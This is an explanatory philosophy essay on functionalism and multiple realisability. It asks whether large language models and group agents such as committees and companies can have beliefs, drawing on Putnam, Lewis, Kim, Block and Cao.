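# Functionalism about belief and whether AI systems and group agents can believe

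## Belief, functional roles and multiple realisability

Functionalism about belief is the view that being a belief consists in playing a certain role among a system's inputs, its other mental states and its behaviour. A state that plays this role is a belief, whatever it is made of. Functionalists usually add that states of different physical kinds can play the same role, a thesis called multiple realisability. Neither idea is specific to humans, or even to animals, and together they raise the question of whether computer systems and organisations can have beliefs too.

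People have long talked about what the central bank believes, or what a chess program thinks its opponent will do. But according to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only in a derivative sense or on accounts that tie belief closely to dispositions. Large language models might qualify on a wider range of accounts, if their capacity to represent things is complex enough.

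### What a belief is

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. The everyday phrase "I believe" often signals doubt or religious conviction, but the philosophical term implies neither. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives examples such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People can believe such things without reflecting on them.

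Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" expresses the same proposition as the German "Schnee ist weiss". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, and different people can take different stances towards the same one. For example, Ann believes that it is raining, Ben hopes that it is, and Carla doubts it. The content of Ann's belief is that it is raining, and her state is a belief because she takes this content to be true.

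Belief and desire differ in their direction of fit. If Ann believes that it is raining but the sky is clear, she is mistaken and should change her mind. If Ben wants rain but the sky is clear, he has made no mistake, and only a change in the weather would satisfy his desire. Beliefs therefore have a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desires have a world-to-mind one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the same distinction to group suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

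Supposition is closer to belief. Someone planning a picnic may suppose that it will rain and work out what she would need in that case, using the proposition as a premise just as she would use a belief. But she can take up the supposition at will and without evidence, and afterwards she may still pack for sunshine. She relies on a belief wherever it is relevant to her deliberation, and she is prepared to act on it.

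A belief can also last for years without coming to mind. In one of the Stanford entry's examples, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then doesn't think about it for several days until a video about molluscs reminds Kai of it. Kai has the belief throughout. Philosophers call it an occurrent belief while Kai is thinking it and a standing belief when Kai isn't. A passing thought need not be a belief. A nervous traveller may picture the oven still on at home while knowing that she turned it off.

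Some beliefs also seem not to need a stored item of their own. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in the ordinary sense of the word, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. It is implausible that her memory holds a separate entry for each. Many philosophers say that she believes the first proposition explicitly and the others implicitly, because she could immediately derive them from it.

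### Functional roles

Philosophers did not fully work out functionalism until the last third of the twentieth century. The easiest way to understand it is to start with two older theories that its supporters rejected.

Logical behaviourists claimed that statements about the mind are equivalent in meaning to statements about dispositions to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example "Henry has a toothache", which would mean roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and to rub his jaw. Likewise, "Gene believes that it is going to rain" would mean that Gene is disposed to take an umbrella when he goes out. But if Gene enjoys singing in the rain, he may believe that it will rain and still leave the umbrella at home. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this difficulty in 1957. No particular behaviour follows from a belief alone, because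 what people do also depends on their desires and their other beliefs. The behaviourist can reply that Gene would take an umbrella if he wanted to stay dry and thought that umbrellas keep off the rain, but that reply uses the mental vocabulary that behaviourists had set out to replace.

Identity theorists, including U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s, proposed instead that mental kinds are brain kinds, much as water is H2O. The stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. This theory explains how mental states can cause behaviour, but it seems to imply that a creature without our kind of brain cannot share our mental states, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. In 1967 Hilary Putnam objected that pain seems to occur in mammals, reptiles and even octopuses, and that a single physical-chemical kind is very unlikely to be present in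 all these animals when and only when they are in pain.

Functionalists agree with identity theorists that mental states are internal states that affect behaviour, and with behaviourists that a state's connection to behaviour is part of what makes it the mental state it is. They do not require mental states to be made of any particular material. The functional role of a belief is the pattern of causes and effects that a state must have to count as that belief. These causes and effects include other mental states.

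The belief that it is raining might have roughly this role. Looking out at the rain in good light typically causes the belief. So does inference. For example, someone who believes that the cat has come in soaked, and that it does so only when it is raining, will typically conclude that it is raining. The belief then combines with desires to produce intentions, such as the intention to take an umbrella, and when conditions favour sincerity it typically leads the believer to say that it is raining. The qualification "typically" is needed because a belief that someone keeps to herself is still a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, functionalists often endorse the general view without spelling out such relations, and they disagree about which are essential.

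### Writing the role down

A definition of this kind looks circular because it defines the belief partly in terms of a desire, and the definition of the desire will in turn refer to beliefs. The functionalist therefore seems no better off than the behaviourist.

Putnam's early answer came from computing. The instructions for a simple computing machine consist of lines of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it goes into state S2 and produces output O1". Together, these lines form a table that defines each state without describing the machine's parts. But each state in the table is a total state of the machine, whereas a person has many beliefs and desires at once. Most functionalists have therefore adopted a method that David Lewis developed in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) from a technique of the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

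The method starts from a theory that uses mental terms freely. Here is a toy theory with two clauses:

1. Evidence of rain tends to cause the belief that it is raining.
2. The belief that it is raining, together with the desire to stay dry, tends to cause the carrying of an umbrella.

The next step is to join the clauses with "and", to put a variable in place of each mental term, and to state that there are states which fit the variables. This gives the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

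∃x ∃y (evidence of rain tends to cause x, and x together with y tends to cause the carrying of an umbrella)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". In words, there are states x and y such that evidence of rain tends to cause x, and x and y together tend to cause the person to carry an umbrella. Here x replaces the belief and y replaces the desire. According to the toy theory, a person believes that it is raining if and only if she has states related in this way and is in the one that plays the role of x. This removes the circularity, because the sentence defines the belief and the desire together, by their relations to each other and to things outside the mind.

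This version is much too loose, because a wish to show off a new umbrella would fit y about as well as the desire to stay dry does. A complete theory would need many more clauses about y, for instance that it leads people caught without an umbrella to run for a doorway. Those clauses would bring in further mental states, such as the belief that umbrellas keep off the rain, and each would need its own variable and clauses. The theory would also have to remove less obvious mental terms. "Evidence of rain" would have to refer to something like water striking the window or the skin, since an experience of seeing rain is itself a mental state, and "carrying an umbrella" would have to describe a movement without presupposing an intention behind it.

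The Ramsey method produces a very long sentence about stimuli, behaviour and causal relations, with variables in place of the mental terms. Ned Block remarks in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists have tended to treat input and output terms quite differently from mental terms. The method replaces only the mental terms, so a theory that defines belief this way still has to specify what counts as an input and what counts as behaviour.

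### Realisers and multiple realisability

A Ramsey sentence leaves open which states fit its variables. Lewis introduced the idea with a story about a detective who reconstructs a crime by describing what X, Y and Z did. The listeners can follow the account before they know who X, Y and Z are, and they later find out by discovering which people fit it. Lewis likewise thinks that a mental state is whatever occupies a particular causal role, and that it is up to science to discover what that is.

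The realiser of a functional role is the physical or organisational state that plays the role in a particular system. In Ann, the realiser of the belief that it is raining is presumably some state of her brain, but in another system it might be something else. The thesis of multiple realisability concerns types of state rather than tokens, which are single occurrences of a type. When Ann and Ben both believe that it is raining, there are two tokens of one type of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* defines a type as multiply realisable if and only if its tokens can have realisers of two or more distinct types.

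Mousetraps are a familiar non-mental example of multiple realisability. Block and Jerry Fodor used it in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability*. One trap snaps a spring-loaded bar on the mouse and another holds it with glue. Both are mousetraps because of what they do to mice, though their parts have little in common. The difference between realisers must be relevant, however. Two spring traps made from different woods hardly show multiple realisability, because they work in the same way.

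Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as a mental example. Humans remember using the hippocampus, and bees using very different tissue, structures called mushroom bodies. He adds that implanted silicon chips might one day perform the same function. If the comparison between humans and bees is sound, memory is multiply realised, meaning that it actually has realisers of different kinds. The chips would support only the weaker claim that memory is multiply realisable, meaning that it could have them. Philosophers disagree about how common actual cases of multiple realisation are.

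### The two candidates

A large language model is a computer program built around a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. They then train it further, for example by rewarding replies that people prefer or solutions that pass a test, until it can answer questions and carry out tasks as an assistant. Ordinary use does not normally change the weights. The network takes in the user's message and produces a fragment of text, the program adds that fragment to the text so far, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. One trained model can serve many users at once. An instance is one running conversation or task, and what a user types in one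 instance does not ordinarily reach the others. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a search engine, a facility for running code, or a file in which the program stores notes for a later session. Suitable tools let a model look up the forecast and move a garden party indoors, instead of only producing text about the weather.

A group agent is an organised collective to which people ascribe its own beliefs and goals, and actions based on them. A newspaper may report, for example, that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low. The usual examples are committees and companies, which are distinguished by their procedures for reaching decisions. An appointments committee has rules about who may vote and how many votes settle a matter. Its secretary records the outcome, other staff write to the candidates on the basis of that record, and at the next meeting the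 members treat the matter as closed unless someone moves to reopen it. A crowd has no such procedures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes John Searle's case of people sitting on the grass who each get up and run for shelter when it starts to rain. They all move at the same time, but each acts on an intention formed independently of the others. Searle compares them with a troupe of actors who make the same dash as part of a play, and who do intend something together. Even a troupe with a shared plan may lack the committee's settled way of forming, recording and revising views.

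Suppose that being a belief consists in playing a certain functional role, and that very different kinds of things can realise this role. Do these two suppositions justify the claim that some language models, or some groups, have beliefs? If not, what else would have to be true of such a system for the claim to follow?

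## The argument from multiple realisability to non-human believers

The argument for non-human believers has three premises, in which p stands for any proposition:

1. To believe that p is to be in a state that plays the functional role of the belief that p.
2. States of different physical kinds can play that role.
3. This system is in a state that plays that role.

The conclusion is that this system believes that p. "This system" might be a language model, a committee or a person.

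The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. If to be a doorstop is to hold a door open, and this brick is holding a door open, then this brick is a doorstop. We can conclude this without knowing that wood and rubber can hold doors open too, and knowing it would not make a brick lying in the garden a doorstop. Likewise, premises 1 and 2 alone imply that believers need not all be physically alike, but they do not establish whether any particular machine or organisation has beliefs.

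### What multiple realisability contributes

Premise 2 is still useful, partly as evidence for premise 1. If creatures with very different bodies share a kind of mental state, a shared role is a more natural candidate for what they have in common than a kind of physical state. This evidence is not conclusive, because they might instead share something else, such as a way of feeling. Hilary Putnam, who introduced multiple realisability into the philosophy of mind, later used it against functionalism itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1988 that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, just as systems in different physical states can. This argument is a serious problem for his early theory, which identified mental states with the states of an abstract machine. It is less serious for functionalists who describe the role of a belief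 in terms of evidence, desires and actions, since they can allow that many different programs realise that role.

Premise 2 also helps against the objection that a computer is made of the wrong material. If silicon circuits can play the role of a belief, the objector has to say what else belief requires. But premise 2 is only that different physical kinds can play the role, and silicon may not be one of them. If premise 3 were true of some computer, it would follow that silicon can play the role. So anyone who doubts that silicon can play it has a reason to reject premise 3 for every computer, before looking at how any of them works. The dispute over multiple realisability therefore matters to the argument, even though the conclusion does not depend on premise 2.

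Whether the premises support talk of non-human beliefs depends on how much the speaker is claiming. If she claims only that such beliefs are possible, she needs premise 1 and a version of premise 2 that covers the materials she has in mind. Claiming that some language model or company has beliefs now requires premises 1 and 3, and therefore evidence about that particular system.

She may also mean that the attribution is literally true. People can usefully say that an old car doesn't want to start without supposing that it has desires. To claim more than this about a language model, she has to take premise 1 as an account of what belief is, rather than a rule about when the word is convenient, and premise 3 as saying that the system really has a state with the right causes and effects. Multiple realisability does not establish either claim.

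### Putnam's and Fodor's case

Putnam (1967), in *The Nature of Mental States*, proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" and not a state of the brain. He doubted that all animals in pain share one physical-chemical kind. He also argued that identity theorists were making a very ambitious claim, because they held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state as a matter of natural law, and so in physically possible creatures as well as actual ones. A single mental state that mammals and octopuses share, but that has a different physical correlate in each, would therefore refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such states exist. Biology gives some support to this, since brains differ a great deal across species and unrelated lineages have often evolved similar abilities separately.

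The argument's evidence comes from animals with nervous systems, and its main example is pain. The cases beyond these animals, such as silicon-based androids and Martians full of green slime, are imaginary. They raise a problem for a theory about every possible creature, but they are much weaker evidence that a silicon device could play the role of a belief, because people can imagine such a device without knowing whether it would work. Putnam also did not think that having suitably organised parts was enough to make something a subject of pain, and he added a condition to keep swarms of bees from counting as single subjects of pain.

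Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. His opponents held that each kind of thing in psychology or economics corresponds to a kind in physics. One of his counterexamples, which Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "Special Science"*, discusses, is monetary exchange. People can pay with strings of wampum, which are shell beads, with dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but a law connecting payments with physics would have to look like this:

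x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P1 or P2 or P3 or …

Here P1, P2 and so on are physical descriptions of different ways of paying. Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a list corresponds to no kind in physics and appears in no physical law. Economists can still make generalisations about payments, and Fodor held that psychologists can do the same about mental states.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of a generalisation that a purely physical description would miss. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, takes out his phone and dials 9, then 1. He will almost certainly dial another 1. An observer can predict this because the pedestrian believes there is an emergency and knows the number to call. There are countless physical ways to learn the number, notice an accident and press the keys, and an account of the pedestrian's neurons and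 muscles would cover only one of them. If a software agent with access to a phone dialled the same digits because its states played the same roles, the generalisation about belief would cover it too.

### Whether belief would be a single kind

Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental states have different realisers, but concluded in 1992 that a mental state with very different realisers is not a single scientific kind. He argued that scientific kinds differ in their causal powers, meaning what their instances can bring about, and that an instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. If belief has one realiser in humans and a quite different one in Martians, then human and Martian beliefs have different causal powers and belong to different scientific kinds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a physicalist who accepts multiple realisability must therefore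 either deny that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference, or identify them with physical types. Kim preferred the second option, with a separate identification for each type of physical structure.

His example of a disjunctive kind was jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different compositions. A geologist who has tested a thousand pieces of jadeite has little reason to expect the same results from nephrite. If belief is like jade, the conclusion about non-human believers can still be true, but people can infer less from it. For example, psychologists have found that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Someone who established that a company believes its product is safe could not rely on that research to predict how the company will respond to learning that its safety tests were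 faulty.

Functionalists can reply that some kinds with varied realisers, such as temperature, do support generalisations. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still state laws about temperature in general. Reductionists introduced this example to show that reduction can proceed separately in each domain, but it also suggests that such a reduction need not make the original attributions false, since a solid has a temperature just as literally as a gas does.

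The example does not explain why generalisations hold across such different realisers. The title of Loewer's (2009) *Why is there anything except physics?* comes from a question Fodor asked while defending the special sciences against Kim. Fodor held that some important generalisations concern kinds that correspond to no physical kind, and that this is a fact about the world and not only about what we know.

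Lawrence Shapiro objected in 2000 that these generalisations may be "numbingly dull". Every mousetrap can catch mice, but this only restates what a mousetrap is. Similarly, a functionalist can guarantee only that all believers share whatever the role of belief includes. We would have to investigate the systems to learn whether they have anything else in common, such as how they handle discredited evidence. The objection does not refute premise 1, but it limits what an engineer or an investor could learn from being told that a system has beliefs.

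### The evidence from brains

Other critics questioned whether the animal cases show different realisers of the same mental state. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists routinely compare species and assume that they have mechanisms in common. Researchers have studied vision in macaques, for instance, to find out how human vision works, and they could hardly have succeeded if the two brains did the job in unrelated ways. Bechtel and Mundale suspected that philosophers had been comparing minds and brains at different grains, or levels of detail. If a human and an octopus both withdraw from injury, philosophers say that both are in pain and ignore differences in how they react, yet they treat small differences between the two brains as important. Bechtel and Mundale argued that the apparent multiple realisation disappears at a matching level of detail,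 because the two species then either resemble each other in both pain and brain or differ in both.

John Bickle makes a related point about memory. Humans and bees store memories in different brain structures, but animals as distantly related as mice, sea slugs and fruit flies use the same chain of chemical signals inside their cells to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. By altering one protein in this chain, experimenters have produced animals that learn normally and remember for a short time but cannot form long-term memories. Whether memory has different realisers in these species therefore depends partly on whether we compare brain regions or molecules.

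A functionalist can answer that the role should settle the level of detail. The role of the belief that it is raining is fairly coarse, since people with quick or slow reactions, and good or poor eyesight, can all have that belief. So it is not a mistake to ignore fine psychological differences while noting physical ones. We would also expect animals with common ancestors to share mechanisms, and this does not show that nothing else could play the same role. This reply leaves multiple realisability possible. But Putnam had claimed that the animal kingdom makes it very likely, and the shared mechanisms weaken the evidence for that claim.

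In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, Thomas Polger and Shapiro explain that multiple realisation requires different realisers to perform the same function by different kinds of mechanism, as a digital watch and an analogue watch do. Recovery from brain damage is a harder case. Other parts of the brain sometimes take over from an injured area, but patients usually perform worse than before, so it is not obvious that those parts realise the same function.

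Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, ask why most philosophers remain convinced despite such objections. They suggest that philosophers think of the mind as a kind of computer. One word processor can run on many machines, so if thinking is computation, it seems obvious that thinking can have many realisers too. Polger and Shapiro reply that scientists can describe a process computationally without its being a computation. Digestion takes undigested food as input and yields digested food as output, but stomachs are not computers. They add that even if mental states were computational, it would not be obvious that they were multiply realisable.

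The functionalist does not need to compare brains with computers to establish that a language model computes. The same model can run on different makes of chip, so if one of its states plays the role of a belief, different hardware can realise that state. But this does not show whether any of its states does play that role, and neither does the fact that brains and programs can both process information.

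In *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again*, Polger and Shapiro argue that language models do not change the case for multiple realisability. In their view, the theorists of the 1960s and 1970s expected machines with such linguistic abilities, and expected them sooner, so they set more demanding criteria than fluent language. Those theorists generally agreed that a system has cognitive states only if it satisfies an overall psychological theory, and Polger and Shapiro argue that current language models do not yet fully satisfy one. This is an objection to premise 3, and it leaves open that a later system might satisfy such a theory.

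The functionalist can accept that beliefs come in systems, since a Ramsey sentence already defines each mental state together with many others. But a believer probably does not have to satisfy the whole of a psychological theory, since people who have never felt pain, or who cannot form new memories, still have beliefs. The question is which parts of the theory a system can fail to satisfy and still be a believer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise trace many disputes about language models to disagreements over what language and cognition are.

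### How function limits the choice of materials

Rosa Cao's criticism is unusual because she makes it as a functionalist. In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), she accepts that a mental state is the state it is because of the role it plays, but doubts that many materials could play the roles found in a human brain. Philosophers often imagine surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that receive and send the same signals, so that the person goes on speaking and acting as before. The story is easy to believe if neurons only pass electrical pulses to one another, but Cao draws on decades of neuroscience to argue that they do much more.

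Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through brain tissue and so has effects beyond the connections between cells. Astrocytes, another type of brain cell, help to regulate those connections, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour. Cells use ATP for energy, but neurons and astrocytes also use it to send signals. A replacement chip that copied only the electrical pulses would leave all of this out. Simulating the chemistry on a computer may not be practical either. Simulating even one interaction between two proteins, lasting less than a millisecond, takes an enormous amount of computation, and a simulation that runs too slowly will respond to the world later than a brain would.

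Cao also considers a green brain. Colour is not part of any mental role, so functionalism seems to permit a brain that works exactly like a human one but is green. But there may be no materials that look green and also do everything that brain tissue does. If so, the laws of nature rule out such a brain.

Functionalists usually reply that Cao describes the role of a whole human brain, and that the role of a belief is much less detailed. Two people can both believe that it is raining even if their brain chemistry differs, perhaps because one takes antidepressants. Cao allows that other materials may realise narrow capacities under restricted conditions, and mentions the striking success of some artificial neural networks at such tasks. Her doubts are about the full set of states that make up ordinary mental life. Belief falls between these two cases. Its role is less detailed than that of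 a whole brain, but it is hardly a narrow capacity, because a belief can bear on anything its owner does.

Cao also warns against judging the process by its results. A chess move is the same move whether a player speaks it, displays it on a screen or pushes a piece across the board. This shows that the move can take different physical forms, but not that the process of choosing it can. Similarly, if a language model and a meteorologist give the same forecast, their agreement does not show that the same role is played in both.

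A state that can be realised in several materials cannot necessarily be realised in all of them. Shipbuilders make hulls from wood, steel and fibreglass, but they could not use sugar. Showing that bees and humans realise memory differently shows nothing about silicon, and success with silicon would show little about companies, whose working parts are people and documents, so each candidate needs its own evidence. Speed alone could disqualify a candidate, but only if the role of belief includes a time limit. A committee may take a month to consider a letter that a person would answer in a minute, so no committee could play a role that requires responding within seconds.

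### Lewis's madman and Martian

The functionalists discussed so far agree that a system's beliefs depend on the roles of its own states. David Lewis rejected this. His reasons come from two imaginary characters in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). The Martian is in pain when cavities in his feet inflate, and this state has the usual causes and effects of pain. The madman is human and his pain is the same brain state as other humans' pain, but it has peculiar causes and effects. Exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it makes him think about mathematics. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain. An identity theorist who equates pain with a human brain state has to deny that the Martian is in pain, and a functionalist who looks only at the individual has to deny that the madman is.

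Lewis's solution was to define pain relative to a population. As Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, a state is pain for a population if it plays the role of pain in almost all members of that population. An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his brain state plays the role of pain in most humans, and the Martian is in pain because inflated foot cavities play that role in Martians.

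Lewis therefore identifies pain with its realiser in each population, which allows the realiser to vary between populations. He compares such identity claims to statements about a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "The winning number is 61" seem inconsistent, but both can be true if they concern different weeks. Similarly, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, so Putnam's octopuses are not a counterexample to this kind of identity theory.

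Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, applied the same idea to belief. He compared a person with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose a certain hardware state in this model is that of having a particular number stored in register 17, but in one defective calculator the state no longer has its normal effects. Lewis thought we should still say the number is in the register, because that is what the state is in calculators of this type. Likewise, a man might believe he is a fool even if the state plays an odd role in him, because in humans generally that state is the belief that one is a fool.

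On this view, premise 1 has to change. To believe that p is to be in a state that typically plays the role of that belief in the appropriate population. Premise 3 is then not enough, because a system might have a state that plays the role in that system alone. The argument also needs a claim about which population the system belongs to and what that state does in the other members.

For a new kind of system, it may be unclear which population is appropriate. Lewis gave four considerations for choosing one: the population should preferably be human, since the concept is ours; the individual should belong to it; the individual should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Alward applies these to an intelligent robot. The robot belongs to the class of robots with its design and is not exceptional in it, but that class is neither human nor a natural kind.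 The human population meets only the other two considerations. If it were the appropriate population, the robot could believe that it is raining only by being in the state that realises this belief in human brains. A robot without neurons is never in that state, so the objection about the wrong material would apply again.

Alward argues that changing the weights does not solve the problem. Favouring the robot's own design class requires being unexceptional to count for more than being human. But the madman might also belong to a wider biological group, in most of whose members the same brain state plays the odd role it plays in him. Keeping the human population as the appropriate one for him requires the opposite weighting.

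Lewis did not think his considerations would settle every hard case, and he allowed that what someone believes may be partly indeterminate when several populations remain candidates. His calculator example suggests a way to handle the robot, because a model of calculator is not a natural kind either, and Lewis still treated it as the relevant population. Copies of one trained language model have the same weights, so they resemble each other at least as closely as calculators of one type do. If these copies form the appropriate population, a researcher can find out what a state typically does by studying many of them.

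This still makes a system's beliefs depend partly on other systems. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide, and a Materialistic Trilemma*, points out a strange consequence. Suppose the madman's state plays the role of hunger in him and a few others. If he killed everyone outside this group, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would become hunger without any change in his brain. Lewis's 1983 version makes this harder to achieve because it also counts how members of the kind might have been. Lewis admitted that his view was a compromise, and he thought the dependence on others was limited because most individuals cannot be exceptional.

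Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more technical problem. In a very large population, swapping one individual for another barely changes what is typical. Elliott argues that if typical roles are a matter of statistics, an interpreter can therefore reassign one person's states almost at will and still fit the population. Any consistent set of beliefs could then be ascribed to anyone. He sees this as a reason to refine Lewis's theory rather than abandon it.

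Companies raise the opposite difficulty because they vary so much. One may keep its settled views in board minutes and another in a database, so no single kind of record plays the role of belief in all of them. Discussing a similar problem for humans, Lewis wrote that if people differed greatly in their internal workings, the relevant kind might contain only one actual person, together with the ways that person might have been. For a company with a unique way of keeping its decisions, this would bring the argument close to its original form, because what mattered would be the role its records play in that company, now and in other circumstances it might have faced.

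## How the choice of role decides who counts as a believer

Whether functionalists look at one system or at a whole population, they have to specify the role that makes a state a belief. Until they do, functionalism implies nothing about whether a particular machine or committee has beliefs. Two functionalists could agree on every fact about how a machine works and still disagree about whether it has beliefs, because one of them includes more in the role.

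Block's example of a drinks machine shows how little a role might include. The machine sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels and dimes. It starts in state S1, where a dime produces a Coke and leaves it in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and puts it into S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. We could call S2 the belief that the customer has paid five cents, since S2 occurs because she paid five cents and causes the machine to release a Coke when she pays five more. Block remarks that no functionalist would say such a machine has desires, and presumably none would say it has beliefs either. But to explain why not, a functionalist has to say what else a belief does.

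### Too many believers or too few

Block argued in 1978 that functionalists face a dilemma. If they describe the role loosely, their theory attributes mental states to things that have none, and Block calls it liberal. If they tie the role to human psychology, the theory denies mental states to things that have them, and he calls it chauvinist. Block doubted that any description of the role would avoid both faults.

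His argument concerns two versions of the theory. Common-sense functionalism defines the role of belief by applying the Ramsey method to what everyone knows about the mind, such as the fact that people who see rain tend to believe it is raining. Psychofunctionalism applies the method to a scientific theory of psychology instead, so the role can include processes that most people have never heard of, such as how memory searches for one item and compares it with others.

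The two versions also differ over inputs and outputs. Common-sense functionalists describe these in terms of what anyone can observe, such as nearby objects and limb movements, whereas psychofunctionalists can use nerve signals. A completely paralysed person may believe that it is raining even though she can't fetch an umbrella or mention the rain. Psychofunctionalists can more easily accommodate her belief, because they can count the nerve signals that would normally have moved her as outputs.

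But psychofunctionalism is too strict in other cases. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and study their philosophy journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps Martians are born with abilities that we have to learn, or rely on a large memory where we rely on calculation. If a theory of human psychology determines what counts as a belief, the Martians have no beliefs, because the theory is not true of them. Block thinks this would be crude chauvinism, because the differences need not give us any reason to doubt that Martians think and want things.

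Block accepts that a universal psychology covering humans and Martians alike would solve the problem. However, psychologists would first have to decide which systems the theory should cover, and if they used some other account of the mind to decide, that account would determine which systems have minds. They could instead start from a provisional list, as other sciences do, and revise it as they found generalisations. Whether chatbots or companies belonged on the list would then depend partly on which generalisations held.

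The same dilemma arises with inputs and outputs. If a functionalist requires only that a system have some inputs and outputs, connected to its inner states in the right pattern, a rich enough hobbyist might arrange a small country's finances so that its credits, debits and growth rates copied the pattern of his own mind. Block takes it as given that the economy of Bolivia could not have mental states, however anyone distorted it. Yet if the functionalist requires movements of arms and legs, she rules out intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, as well as most committees and chatbots, which act mainly through documents, payments and text. She could require assertions instead, but asserting something is a mental act, and she set out to define mental states without using mental terms.

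Block thinks functionalists now have to show how a description could avoid both faults, but he does not claim to have refuted functionalism. They can reasonably reply that some vagueness is harmless, because there may be no definite answer about whether a very simple animal has beliefs. That reply does not help with the Martians or Bolivia, which Block chose because he thought the answers were clear.

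### The China brain

Block's best-known example of excessive liberalism starts with a robot that has a human-looking body and a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, and buttons control the nerves that move the body. A group of tiny men watch the lights. A letter on a wall card shows the current state of the whole system. Each man follows one line of a machine table that describes a particular person. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. None of the men needs to understand what the robot is doing, yet together they make it respond just as that person would.

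In the larger version, the government of China agrees to run the experiment for an hour. Each of the country's billion inhabitants (Block's figure) replaces one of the tiny men and communicates with the others and with the body by two-way radio. Satellites visible to everyone display the letter for the current state. Block argues that an hour is long enough because a system's functional organisation depends on both what it does and what it would have done with other inputs. If the nation would have followed the table whatever the body encountered during that hour, it has the organisation the table describes.

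One objection is that a billion people with radios would be far too slow to form a mind. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that they seem almost motionless to us and we could follow their conversations only by time-lapse photography. Their slowness would not show that they lacked minds. If this is right, a committee that takes a month to consider a letter could still believe something about it.

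Another objection is that nothing with a mind can have parts that have minds. Putnam's condition about swarms of bees was of this kind. Block replies with a story about tiny people who build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so as to imitate ordinary matter. A human colonist arrives, eats food grown from this matter and breathes air made of it. After some years, her body consists mostly of the tiny crews and their ships. Her brain works as before, and Block thinks she can still think and feel pain. If he is right, a committee is not prevented from having beliefs merely because its members have minds.

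Many people find it absurd that the nation of China could have a mind for an hour. Block is mainly concerned with qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain or seeing red. If the nation has the same functional organisation as a person in pain but feels nothing, then being in pain takes more than functional organisation. It is less clear that anything similar follows about belief.

Block himself gives a reason for treating experience and belief differently. It seems possible for two people to be functionally alike even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. There is no obvious parallel for beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that the shop is open and the bank is shut, while Ben believes the reverse. It is hard to see how they could be functionally alike, since they would act differently in some circumstances. If each needed both cash and milk, for example,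 Ann would go to the shop and Ben would go to the bank.

Block also describes a version in which the tiny men carry out the basic operations of human psychology, with one man fetching items from a list and another comparing them. Every psychological theory that is true of us is true of this system. Block doubts only whether it has qualia, and he accepts that we have good reason to credit it with propositional attitudes. If psychologists found that remembering something consists of storing a sentence-like object, and one of the men had stored such an object, we might have reason to say that the system remembered it.

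The original version is different, because following a machine table might involve none of the processes that psychologists find in people. Here Block doubts whether the system has any mental states at all. The China brain therefore bears on belief only as an objection to common-sense functionalism and similar views that ignore those processes. The strength of the objection depends on how people imagine the case. In a popular variant, each citizen imitates one neuron, which would reproduce our psychological mechanisms as well as our behaviour. Block considers such a device in a note and reports that intuition breaks down there.

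Experience and belief are hard to separate when the belief is about one's own experience. If the person whom the nation imitates has a headache, she also believes that she has one, and the nation is in a state with the same role as that belief. If the nation has no headache, either its belief is false or it does not have the belief. Anyone who thinks that people cannot be wrong about their own pains has to say that the nation lacks the belief, and so has to deny that playing the role is enough for belief. Block thinks that people can be wrong about their own pains. The difficulty does not obviously extend to beliefs about other things, such as the weather.

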